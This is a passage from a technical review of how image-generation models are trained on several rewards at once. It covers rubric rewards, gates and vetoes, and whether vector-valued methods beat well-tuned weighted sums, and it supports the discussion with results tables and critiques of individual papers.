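1. A vision-language model explains why people preferred one image in each pair, and turns the explanations into rules.
2. A second vision-language model, the judge, estimates the probability that each image satisfies each rule.
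3. A logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the human choices. A penalty on large weights pushes those of redundant rules to zero, and the method keeps only rules with positive weights.
4. The method finds pairs that the current rules rank wrongly, generates new rules to explain them, and repeats the process for up to ten rounds.

The reward is the weighted sum of the judge's probabilities. With negative weights, an image could get a higher reward by breaking a rule. Keeping only positive weights raised accuracy on an outside set of human preferences from 59.2% to 60.1%. The judge also applies a gate that passes the image on any rule about something the prompt doesn't mention.

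The paper illustrates the need for such rules with a prompt for a conical chef hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPS v3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPS v3 still gave the picture a high score. The model trained on the learned rules kept the hat, the snowball and their positions.

The next table compares the rewards on two prompt-following benchmarks. AutoRule, an earlier method, also extracts rules from explanations but weights them equally. Both sets of rules came from HPS v3's preference data.

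| Training reward | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPS v3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| Learned rules and weights | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

On three of the four tests, most of the improvement over HPS v3 came from using rules at all, while learning the weights and refining the rules added less than a point. Thirty students chose the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts. They picked the learned-rule model's picture 44.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance, though 20 prompts is a small sample.

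The learned rules also show what the raters valued. In the set fitted to HPS v3's data, the rule with the largest weight (1.52) favours realistic and sophisticated lighting. Another (0.76) favours composition and atmosphere over literal accuracy, including object counts, when the picture looks much better. The rule against leaving out requested objects to make a scene more appealing has a weight of only 0.02. Learning a rubric from preferences therefore doesn't remove a bias towards looks, but a developer can read the rules and change the weights, which is much harder with HPS v3.

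### The rewards in the Arena recipe

Ban and colleagues combine a learned preference score with rubrics. The researchers all list an affiliation with Arena Intelligence, which runs the public site that supplied the 5 million votes for their reward model. Their main experiments use DiffusionNFT to train FLUX.2-dev, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

The first runs used the preference score alone as the reward, which kept rising during training while the pictures stopped improving and then got worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared five checkpoints from each run with the original model on 1,000 prompts. The best checkpoint trained on the Arena reward model won 50.7% of comparisons, while the run trained on PickScore was already losing at its first checkpoint. On faithfulness to the prompt, both runs lost to the original model and kept getting worse, although the Arena run's pictures remained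 at least as attractive as the original's.

The faithfulness reward uses a checklist with an average of 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt. Unlike RubricRL's list, it records which questions depend on others. If a prompt asks for a red boat left of a pier and the boat is missing, the questions about its colour and position fail too. Leaving out an object therefore lowers the reward more than drawing it in the wrong colour.

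Rewarding requested content can lead a model to add too much. One prompt asked for children's toys only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and a model trained on preference and faithfulness also put a solid toy horse on the table. Ban and colleagues therefore added a constraint reward, a second checklist about what should not be in the picture. One standard question is whether the image is free of prominent objects that the prompt did not request.

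The last component is a pair of fault detectors. Hong and colleagues had shown that common rewards miss structural faults, and Ban and colleagues looked for the faults their own training produced. They examined 205 failed pictures from their first trained model and found two recurring problems, garbled text and a drift towards photorealism when the prompt specified another style. One detector checks a single picture for garbled text. The other checks for drift by comparing the picture with one from the original model for the same prompt, because drift is hard to judge from one picture alone.

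### How gates and vetoes change the sum

The algorithm normalises the preference, faithfulness and constraint signals separately before combining them. GDPO does this within each prompt's group, but Ban and colleagues use the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch of 1,152 images.

The constraint reward then passes through a gate, which counts it only for prompts that a language model has labelled strict, rather than neutral or open. These make up about 31% of the training prompts. A request for a spaceship with no background is strict, while a request for a country road in an Impressionist style leaves room for a woman or some flowers. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts, and their labels matched the model's on whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases. The detectors have gates too, so a photorealistic picture counts as a fault only if the prompt asks for a different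 style.

Let $z_{\text{pref}}$, $z_{\text{faith}}$ and $z_{\text{con}}$ be the normalised scores. The gate $g$ is 1 for a strict prompt and 0 otherwise, and $v$ is 1 if an active detector finds a fault. The veto removes any positive preference score from a faulty image:

$$\bar z_{\text{pref}}=z_{\text{pref}}-v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}},0)$$

$$R=\bar z_{\text{pref}}+z_{\text{faith}}+g\,z_{\text{con}}$$

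All the weights are 1. Suppose a strict prompt asks for a napkin on a café table, and the model draws three pictures with these invented scores:

| Picture | Preference | Faithfulness | Constraint | Total without veto | Total with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: attractive, garbled words on the napkin | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| B: a little plainer, no words | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
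| C: unattractive, garbled words | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

For picture A, the detector sets $v=1$, so the preference score becomes $1.5-1.5=0$ and the total falls from 1.7 to 0.2. To get the advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean total and divides by the batch's standard deviation, which we can take to be 1. The veto changes A's advantage from +0.7 to −0.3, so training makes A less likely instead of more likely. Picture C's total stays the same because its preference score was not positive.

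Picture B gets no reward for being free of garbled words. Ban and colleagues chose this because a reward for passing the detector would give the model something new to exploit.

The veto has a weakness when the whole group scores low on preference. Suppose all three pictures had preference scores two points lower, so that A's was −0.5. The veto would then remove nothing, and A would again have the highest total, with the same advantage of +0.7 as without the veto. This could easily happen, because Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix the zero point of the scores for each prompt, so one prompt's pictures can all score below the batch average regardless of their quality. Subtracting each group's mean preference score before applying the veto would solve the problem.

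Ban and colleagues train one model with the gated constraint but no detectors, and a second that adds the vetoes. They then average the two LoRA adapters equally to get the final model, much as Rewarded Soups does.

### Was the plain sum the problem?

Each number is the percentage of comparisons that a model won against the original FLUX.2-dev. Gemini judged the comparisons in the first column and the PickScore column. The PickScore column comes from separate runs that used PickScore instead of the Arena reward model. The last column uses 791 public prompts that Ban and colleagues did not use for training or choosing checkpoints.

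| Training | Gemini judge | GPT-5.4 judge | PickScore version | Other public prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 55.7 | 57.7 | 55.6 |
| Constraint added for every prompt | 60.5 | 55.6 | 52.0 | 49.9 |
| Constraint added with gate | 64.2 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 56.3 |
| Gated constraint, detectors added to the sum | 52.6 | 47.3 | 41.9 | 46.7 |
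| Gated constraint and vetoes | 63.5 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 56.3 |
| Average of the two gated models | 66.0 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 60.1 |

The paper says that a naive weighted average leads to poor training, but none of its runs average the recipe's own raw scores. The closest run to a standard baseline uses Zheng and colleagues' mixture of rewards for DiffusionNFT, and it won only 29.0% of comparisons judged by Gemini. But that run used different rewards and trained in stages on different prompts, so its low win rate is weak evidence against weighted sums.

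The third row is a better baseline because it sums three normalised rewards with equal weights. With the Arena reward model, the gate raised its win rate under Gemini from 60.5% to 64.2%. The gate made almost no difference under GPT-5.4 but a larger one with PickScore and on the other public prompts. In the last two cases, adding the constraint for every prompt was worse than leaving it out, so the gate mainly prevented harm from a reward that doesn't suit every prompt.

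Adding the detectors to the sum did much more damage. This may be partly due to the weight, because Ban and colleagues tested only a weight of 1. If they normalised the detector score like the others and 5% of pictures had a fault, its standard deviation would be 0.22 and a single fault would lower the sum by 4.6 points. A much smaller weight could have worked better. A veto needs no weight, but the model with vetoes was no better overall than the one without detectors. It won more often because of faithfulness and clean lettering, while the model without detectors won more often because of composition and style.

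Averaging the two models gave the best result in every column. As a control, Ban and colleagues averaged two checkpoints from the same veto run, which reached 64.4% with Gemini as the judge. They conclude that the benefit comes from combining different reward recipes, but they didn't test whether averaging two separate runs with the same rewards would also help.

When Ban and colleagues repeated the gated run with preference models trained on more votes, the win rate rose from 53.7% with 10,000 votes to 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. All these results come from one random seed per setting. Except on the other public prompts, each result also comes from the best of five checkpoints, chosen on the same prompts used for the comparison. This selection may make the win rates slightly too high.

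### The public votes

Ban and colleagues also entered their models in Arena's public leaderboard, which ranks models by blind votes. FLUX.2-dev's score rose from 1132.8 ± 14 to 1202 ± 13. On Arena's Elo scale, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of head-to-head comparisons. The model without detectors reached 1190.3, so the votes are mostly evidence for the choice of rewards and the gate, not for the vetoes.

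Ideogram-4, a strong open model, rose from 1204 ± 4 to 1224 ± 13, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons with the original. The two intervals are about three points apart, so the gain is probably real but may be small. This version used the gated constraint without vetoes or averaging. Training had damaged Ideogram-4's lettering, so the researchers added an OCR reward. In the automatic tests, judged by Gemini, the model won 26.6% of comparisons with the original when trained on only the preference and OCR rewards, 40.1% with faithfulness added, and 55.3% with the gated constraint added too.

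These blind votes are better evidence than a language model's judgment, but Arena Intelligence runs the leaderboard and took its training prompts and its reward model's training votes from the same site. The result shows that the recipe pleases Arena's users, and people elsewhere may have different tastes. The overlap matters more for comparisons with other companies' models, which may not have trained on such closely matched votes. The best closed model on the leaderboard scored 1261.

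### Z-Reward: a distribution behind each score

Asking a vision-language model for a score from 1 to 5 can hide small differences, because pictures worth 3.8 and 4.2 may both get a 4. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates an expected score from the probability that the model assigns to each score. If the model gives a 60% chance to 4 and a 40% chance to 5, the expected score is 4.4.

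Jin and colleagues at Alibaba collected human scores for prompt alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Annotators used a five-level rubric with 15 to 20 example pictures per level, and could give half points. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model to reason about a picture before predicting its score, then trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the first model's probabilities without writing out the reasoning. The smaller model needs one output token per score instead of about 750, and its gradients can train a generator directly. On the researchers' own test set, it was right 88.6% of the time about which picture people had scored higher, compared with 74.6% for a model of the same size trained only on the human scores.

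The training signal is still a scalar, although the paper presents the method as going beyond scalar rewards. The method takes the expected score for each of the four qualities and combines them into one number with a formula that the paper doesn't specify. Taking the expected score discards the spread of each distribution, so a picture that is certain to get a 3 is treated the same as one that is equally likely to get a 1 or a 5. The spread mainly reflects the model's uncertainty rather than disagreement between users, because the training data usually has one score per picture.

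For 400 new prompts, professional annotators compared pictures the generator made before and after this training, without knowing which was which. The share of post-training pictures they judged better exceeded the share they judged worse by 41.3 percentage points. This is a large improvement from a scalar reward. The study had no generator trained on a rival reward, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the score distributions.

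### How other developers combine rewards

Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025) also began with separate qualities, using a reward model to score instruction following, aesthetics and whether a picture looked AI-generated. To score instruction following, the reward model split the prompt into subjects, attributes, actions, positions and style, and calculated the share of these that the image satisfied. The developers first used DPO on the more objective qualities, then used reinforcement learning.

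In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used rewards for prompt alignment, aesthetics and portraits. The alignment reward includes something like a veto. If an image fails on the most important criteria, which concern the presence and number of objects, its score stays low however well it does on the rest. The team also adjusted the weights for different categories of prompt, which is a softer version of a gate. The trained model reached 1193 Elo in a text-to-image arena, 78 points above its base model. FLUX.2-dev's gain was slightly smaller, at 69 points, but it started from a different base model.

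The Qwen team also compared two ways of training the reward models. They fine-tuned the same vision-language model either on people's scores from 1 to 5 or on their choices between two images, then used each version to train a generator. In the examples shown, the generator trained with the score-based reward model produced finer textures and fewer faults. Scores on a fixed scale are also more practical for a weighted sum, because a 4 is meant to represent the same quality for every prompt, whereas the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score can shift.

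Tencent's *WeLM-Image* (2026) used a rubric for prompt alignment alongside rewards for aesthetics, lettering and natural appearance. For image editing, it scored the requested change, the preservation of everything else and visual quality. It also used instruction following as a gate on the reward. Without the gate, a model would be rewarded for preservation even if it returned the original picture unchanged.

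Other developers use simpler rewards. *Lance* (2026) trained on 20,000 prompts that emphasise lettering, with an OCR model as the reward. Wang and colleagues trained one model on GenEval, OCR and PickScore using tags, without tuning the reward weights. It scored 0.93 on GenEval, 0.96 on OCR and 23.94 on PickScore, while models trained separately on each reward scored 0.97, 0.98 and 24.05.

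## Does vector-valued training beat a well-tuned weighted sum?

Many of the methods described so far beat a weighted sum in their own papers, but the sum often had a handicap. Some researchers added raw scores with very different spreads, some tried only one set of weights, and in a few cases the weighted-sum run barely trained at all. A fair test would take as much care over the weighted sum as over its rival. It needs these controls:

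| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same rewards, prompts and starting model | The winner had better rewards or better prompts |
| Same compute, including runs spent on tuning | The winner trained for longer or had more attempts |
| Rewards rescaled to equal spread | One reward dominated the sum by accident |
| Weights tuned over a wide range | The sum aimed at a different trade-off |
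| Several random seeds | The winner was lucky |
| Held-out evaluators | The winner was better only at exploiting its training rewards |
| Human judges | The automatic judges share a fault with the rewards |

Comparing one model from each method is rarely enough. If the vector method scores higher on aesthetics and the weighted sum scores higher on counting, the weighted sum might have reached the same balance with different weights. The test should therefore compare results from several training settings of each method. A developer who needs only one model could instead use a judge chosen in advance to pick each method's best setting, then compare the two selected models on new prompts.

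If a vector method scores higher than a weighted-sum run on every reward without drifting further from the original model, the weighted-sum run must not have reached its optimum. That would still be a good reason to use the vector method, but a better optimiser for the weighted sum might do just as well.

### The same dispute in multi-task learning

Researchers had a similar argument about multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating how far away they are. The simplest approach adds up the tasks' losses. But the tasks' gradients can conflict, so a step that helps one task harms another. Researchers therefore designed optimisers that compute a gradient for each task and look for a step that helps every task.

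*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin and colleagues, 2022) found that a plain sum of losses matched or beat these optimisers when combined with the usual regularisation from single-task training. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin and colleagues, 2022) found that the optimisers brought no improvement over tuned weighted sums on language and vision tasks.

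In reply, Hu and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) that some small linear networks have Pareto-optimal solutions that no choice of weights can reach. In their experiments, specialised optimisers found balanced solutions that weighted sums missed. This objection holds where a network's limited capacity makes the Pareto front non-convex, but the paper doesn't establish that large image generators have this problem.

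Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) adapt one of these optimisers to DPO for language models in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. Their method starts from the weighted gradient and adds a correction to help the objectives making least progress. It caps each objective's share of the correction at the weight the user gave it. They prove that wherever this training converges, the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero. The correction can change how fast training converges and which of these points it reaches, but the user's weights still define the target.

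### What plain joint training achieves

Zheng and colleagues' DiffusionNFT model showed that a simple weighted sum can improve every score at once. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a second example in *DiffusionART*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, PickScore, CLIPScore and HPS v2.1 together for 500 steps, and found that joint training behaved much like training on one reward. They report only the training reward curves for these runs, which don't show whether other judges would prefer the images.

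DiffusionART also uses a single number per image. For $K$ images $x_i$ of one prompt, with total rewards $R_i$, it computes

$$G\propto\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(R_i-\bar R)(x_i-\bar x)$$

This direction points from the group's worse images towards its better ones. The method rescales $G$ to a fixed size and trains the network to shift its predicted velocity in that direction at every denoising step. The formula is linear in $R$, so the direction for a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the directions for the separate rewards. As in GRPO, a reward with a large spread can therefore dominate.

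Wan and colleagues' video experiment shows how much depends on the optimiser. They trained HunyuanVideo, an open model with 13 billion parameters, with weights of 7:2:1 on text match, visual quality and motion quality. Only the optimiser differed between these runs:

| Optimiser | Text match | Visual quality | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.118 | 5.195 | 1.943 |
| Flow-GRPO-Fast | 1.667 | 3.149 | 1.874 |
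| DanceGRPO | 1.685 | 3.922 | 1.206 |
| DiffusionNFT | 2.096 | 6.827 | 2.683 |
| DiffusionNFT without its stabiliser | −4.480 | 5.543 | 1.839 |
| DiffusionART | 2.111 | 8.970 | 4.224 |

The stabiliser is a slowly updated copy of the model, which generates the training videos and limits the updates. DiffusionNFT and DiffusionART improved all three scores with the same weights, so the two GRPO rows alone don't establish that text match conflicts with visual quality, or that the weighted sum sacrificed one for the other. An apparent conflict between rewards can be a failure of optimisation. The scores come from the model that supplied the training rewards, so they measure how well each optimiser raised those rewards rather than what viewers would prefer.

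### ReCAST's matched runs

*ReCAST* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair test for images. It compares two methods that both use DiffusionNFT, the same rewards and the same amount of training. The "static" baseline is a weighted sum with the same weights at every noise level. ReCAST lets the weights change with the noise level while keeping each reward's overall share unchanged.

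The idea is that different qualities become visible at different stages of denoising. Noisy steps settle the layout, which determines whether a picture can have the right number of giraffes, while later steps settle fine detail. To find out when each reward matters, the researchers take pictures from a stronger generator, add noise up to level $t$, and have the current model finish each one 16 times. If $\bar r_{i,t}$ is the average score on reward $i$, the reward's gain at that level is, with their settings,

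$$\Delta_{i,t}=\log\bar r_{i,t-1}-\log\bar r_{i,t}$$

A large gain means the extra noise destroyed something the reward measures. The method divides each reward's gains by their average, exponentiates the results, and rescales them so that every reward keeps its share and every step has the same total weight.

Suppose there are two denoising steps, one noisy and one clean, and two equally weighted rewards, counting and aesthetics. If counting has relative gains of 1.5 at the noisy step and 0.5 at the clean one, and aesthetics has the reverse, counting gets 73% of the weight at the noisy step and 27% at the clean one. Each step still trains on a weighted sum, so ReCAST tests whether the same weights should apply throughout denoising. It doesn't test Pareto selection or other alternatives to adding rewards.

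Chen, Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on CLIPScore, HPS v2 and PickScore, plus either an OCR or a GenEval reward. They used five sets of weights, one equal and four that each doubled a different reward, and ran three seeds per set, giving 15 matched pairs of runs for each added reward. The table shows averages, and asterisks mark held-out scores.

| Added reward | Score | Untrained | Static | ReCAST | Pairs ReCAST won |
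|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR | OCR | 0.129 | 0.893 | 0.900 | 9 |
| | PickScore | 0.773 | 0.888 | 0.899 | 15 |
| | ImageReward* | 1.140 | 1.422 | 1.482 | 13 |
| | Aesthetic* | 5.388 | 5.486 | 5.578 | 12 |
| | HPS v3* | 12.69 | 12.74 | 13.14 | 11 |
| | UnifiedReward 2* | 3.015 | 3.154 | 3.176 | 11 |
| GenEval | GenEval | 0.244 | 0.873 | 0.874 | 9 |
| | PickScore | 0.790 | 0.911 | 0.908 | 6 |
| | ImageReward* | 1.024 | 1.198 | 1.289 | 9 |
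| | Aesthetic* | 5.949 | 5.864 | 5.968 | 10 |
| | HPS v3* | 9.19 | 8.02 | 8.58 | 10 |
| | UnifiedReward 2* | 2.682 | 2.671 | 2.705 | 9 |

The static column adds evidence about plain joint training. With the OCR reward, the weighted sum improved every training reward and every held-out score. With GenEval, it also raised every training reward, but three of the four held-out scores fell, HPS v3 most clearly. The untrained model's GenEval score of 0.244 is close to what Zheng and colleagues measured without the model's usual sampling aid, so the gains over the untrained model may look larger than they are. The comparison between static and ReCAST doesn't depend on the untrained score.

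ReCAST beat static on all eight average scores in the OCR runs, including CLIPScore and HPS v2. In the GenEval runs, the two tied on the training rewards and ReCAST was ahead on the held-out ones. These results are less certain than 15 independent pairs would be, because runs with the same seed and method continue from the same first-stage checkpoint. In the OCR runs, ReCAST's lead in total reward averaged 0.053 across the three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.049. This average is about 1.9 standard errors above zero, which could easily be chance with so few seeds.

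In the GenEval runs, 84% of ReCAST's average lead over static on ImageReward came from the weighting that doubled the weight on HPS v2. Static scored 0.990 with that weighting, with a standard deviation of 0.562, so at least one run probably went badly. With equal weights, static was slightly ahead on three of the four held-out scores. Avoiding an occasional bad run would be useful, but ReCAST was similarly unstable when the researchers doubled the weight on CLIPScore (1.014, with a standard deviation of 0.540).

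The OCR runs don't settle whether better weights would have closed the gap. ReCAST with equal weights matched or beat four of the five static weightings on every training reward. It fell just short of the fifth on OCR (0.908 against 0.910) and beat it on the rest. Doubling one weight was therefore not enough to close the gap. But the researchers describe summing raw rewards, whose spreads can differ by far more than a factor of two, so balancing them could take larger changes in the weights. Doubling the OCR weight cut the static sum's HPS v2 score from 0.288 to 0.255, which suggests that OCR already had a strong influence. Yet the researchers never gave OCR less weight than all the other rewards.

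ReCAST also requires compute that the matched runs don't include. Measuring the gains for 25 denoising steps takes about 90 GPU-hours, compared with 37 for one run of the OCR stage. A developer could use that time for two more static runs with other weights, although the measurements can be reused across runs.

Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the two methods on 1,000 OCR prompts and chose ReCAST's images 57.2% of the time on average, ranging from 47.8% to 65.4% depending on the weights. Chen, Ban and colleagues give no overall result from this judge for the GenEval runs. No people judged the images.

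### Language-model comparisons

Language-model researchers have compared weighted sums with more elaborate methods more often than text-to-image researchers have, and their results show how much a baseline's settings matter. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. Their main method adjusts the weights during training, raising the weight of a reward whose gradient is large or points in the same direction as the other rewards' gradients.

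The table compares it with fixed weights of 0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 each for brevity and clarity. Each cell gives accuracy, average length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the undominated checkpoints of a run. The last column comes from another experiment in the same paper, which used the same weights but different training settings, including a constant learning rate.

| Algorithm | Changing weights | Fixed weights | Fixed weights, other settings |
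|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6% / 650 / 0.980 | 83.5% / 842 / 0.950 | 83.7% / 650 / 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | 80.2% / 1,202 / 0.868 | 75.5% / 1,361 / 0.825 | 77.8% / 676 / 0.985 |
| RLOO | 82.0% / 701 / 0.980 | 83.0% / 824 / 0.940 | 83.0% / 565 / 0.967 |

With GRPO, changing the weights seems to save almost 200 tokens per answer. Fixed weights saved just as many under the other settings, with almost the same accuracy and clarity. With REINFORCE, an older algorithm, changing the weights still gave more accurate answers, but fixed weights gave much shorter and clearer ones. The advantage over a weighted sum therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers set up the sum.

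Lu and colleagues' other method multiplies the weighted reward by $0.5+1.5\tanh(\Delta HV)$, where $\Delta HV$ is how much the latest checkpoint added to the hypervolume. Every answer in a training step gets the same multiplier, so the balance between rewards doesn't change. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would cancel the multiplier, unless a drift penalty enters the reward separately. Yet in one GRPO comparison, accuracy was 1.8 points higher with the multiplier. If the multiplier did cancel, that difference is a rough measure of how much such runs vary by chance.

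He and Maghsudi (2025) take a different approach, PAMA, in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*. It sets negative advantages to zero, then chooses the weights that bring each output's combined advantage as close to zero as possible. The combined advantage is then the smallest of the individual ones, so it is positive only if the output is above average on every goal. Although PAMA comes from multi-objective optimisation, it is close to the minimum rule, a nonlinear scalar.

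He and Maghsudi trained GPT-2 to write film reviews that were both positive and long. Over eight trials, PAMA scored well above a fixed weighted sum on both goals. In a test with humour and length, the model trained on the weighted sum learned to write long text but barely improved its humour, as would happen if the length reward had a much larger spread. Lu and colleagues' own version of PAMA reached only 36.0% accuracy on the mathematics task with GRPO, while fixed equal weights reached 83.2%. PAMA's code was not public, so their version may differ from the original. The task may also suit PAMA badly, because few answers are above average on accuracy, brevity and clarity at once.

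In *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions correctly with few calls to external tools. Their method, ParetoPO, first uses a smoothed version of Lu and colleagues' multiplier. In a second stage, it sorts each group of answers into Pareto ranks and bases the advantage on the rank, using a weighted sum only to order answers within a rank. The table shows accuracy and the average number of tool calls on mathematics problems (MATH500) and factual questions (Natural Questions).

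| Training | MATH500 | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MO-GRPO | 71.2% / 2.0 | 41.2% / 1.8 |
| ParetoPO | 80.0% / 0.9 | 48.0% / 0.9 |
| ParetoPO without Pareto ranking | 77.0% / 1.0 | 46.9% / 1.0 |
| ParetoPO with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 | 71.5% / 0.6 | 41.3% / 0.6 |

ParetoPO beat MO-GRPO by 8.8 points on MATH500, but Pareto ranking accounts for only 3.0 of them, or 15 problems out of 500. On Natural Questions, it accounts for 1.1 of the 6.8 points. The weights made a bigger difference on MATH500, where changing them from 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for tool use, as in the main runs, to 0.2 and 0.8 lowered the score by 8.5 points. ParetoPO still requires choosing weights, and Li and colleagues don't report tuning them separately for the version without Pareto ranking.

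### Controls in the image experiments

No experiment below met all the controls. The marks apply only to each experiment's comparison with a weighted sum, so a human study against some other model doesn't count. "Partly" under tuned weights means the researchers tried a few preset options, and a dash means the control was absent or not reported.

| Experiment | Same rewards and training compute | Equal spreads | Tuned weights | Several seeds | Held-out judges | Human judges |
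|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BalancedDPO | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| CaPO | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Flow-Multi (no weighted-sum run) | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| POCA | Yes | – | – | – | – | Partly |
| Optimal transport | Partly | – | Partly | – | – | Yes |
| MapReduce LoRA | Partly | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| ParetoSlider | Yes | – | Partly | – | Partly | – |
| Arena recipe | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
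| ReCAST | Yes | – | Partly | Yes | Yes | – |
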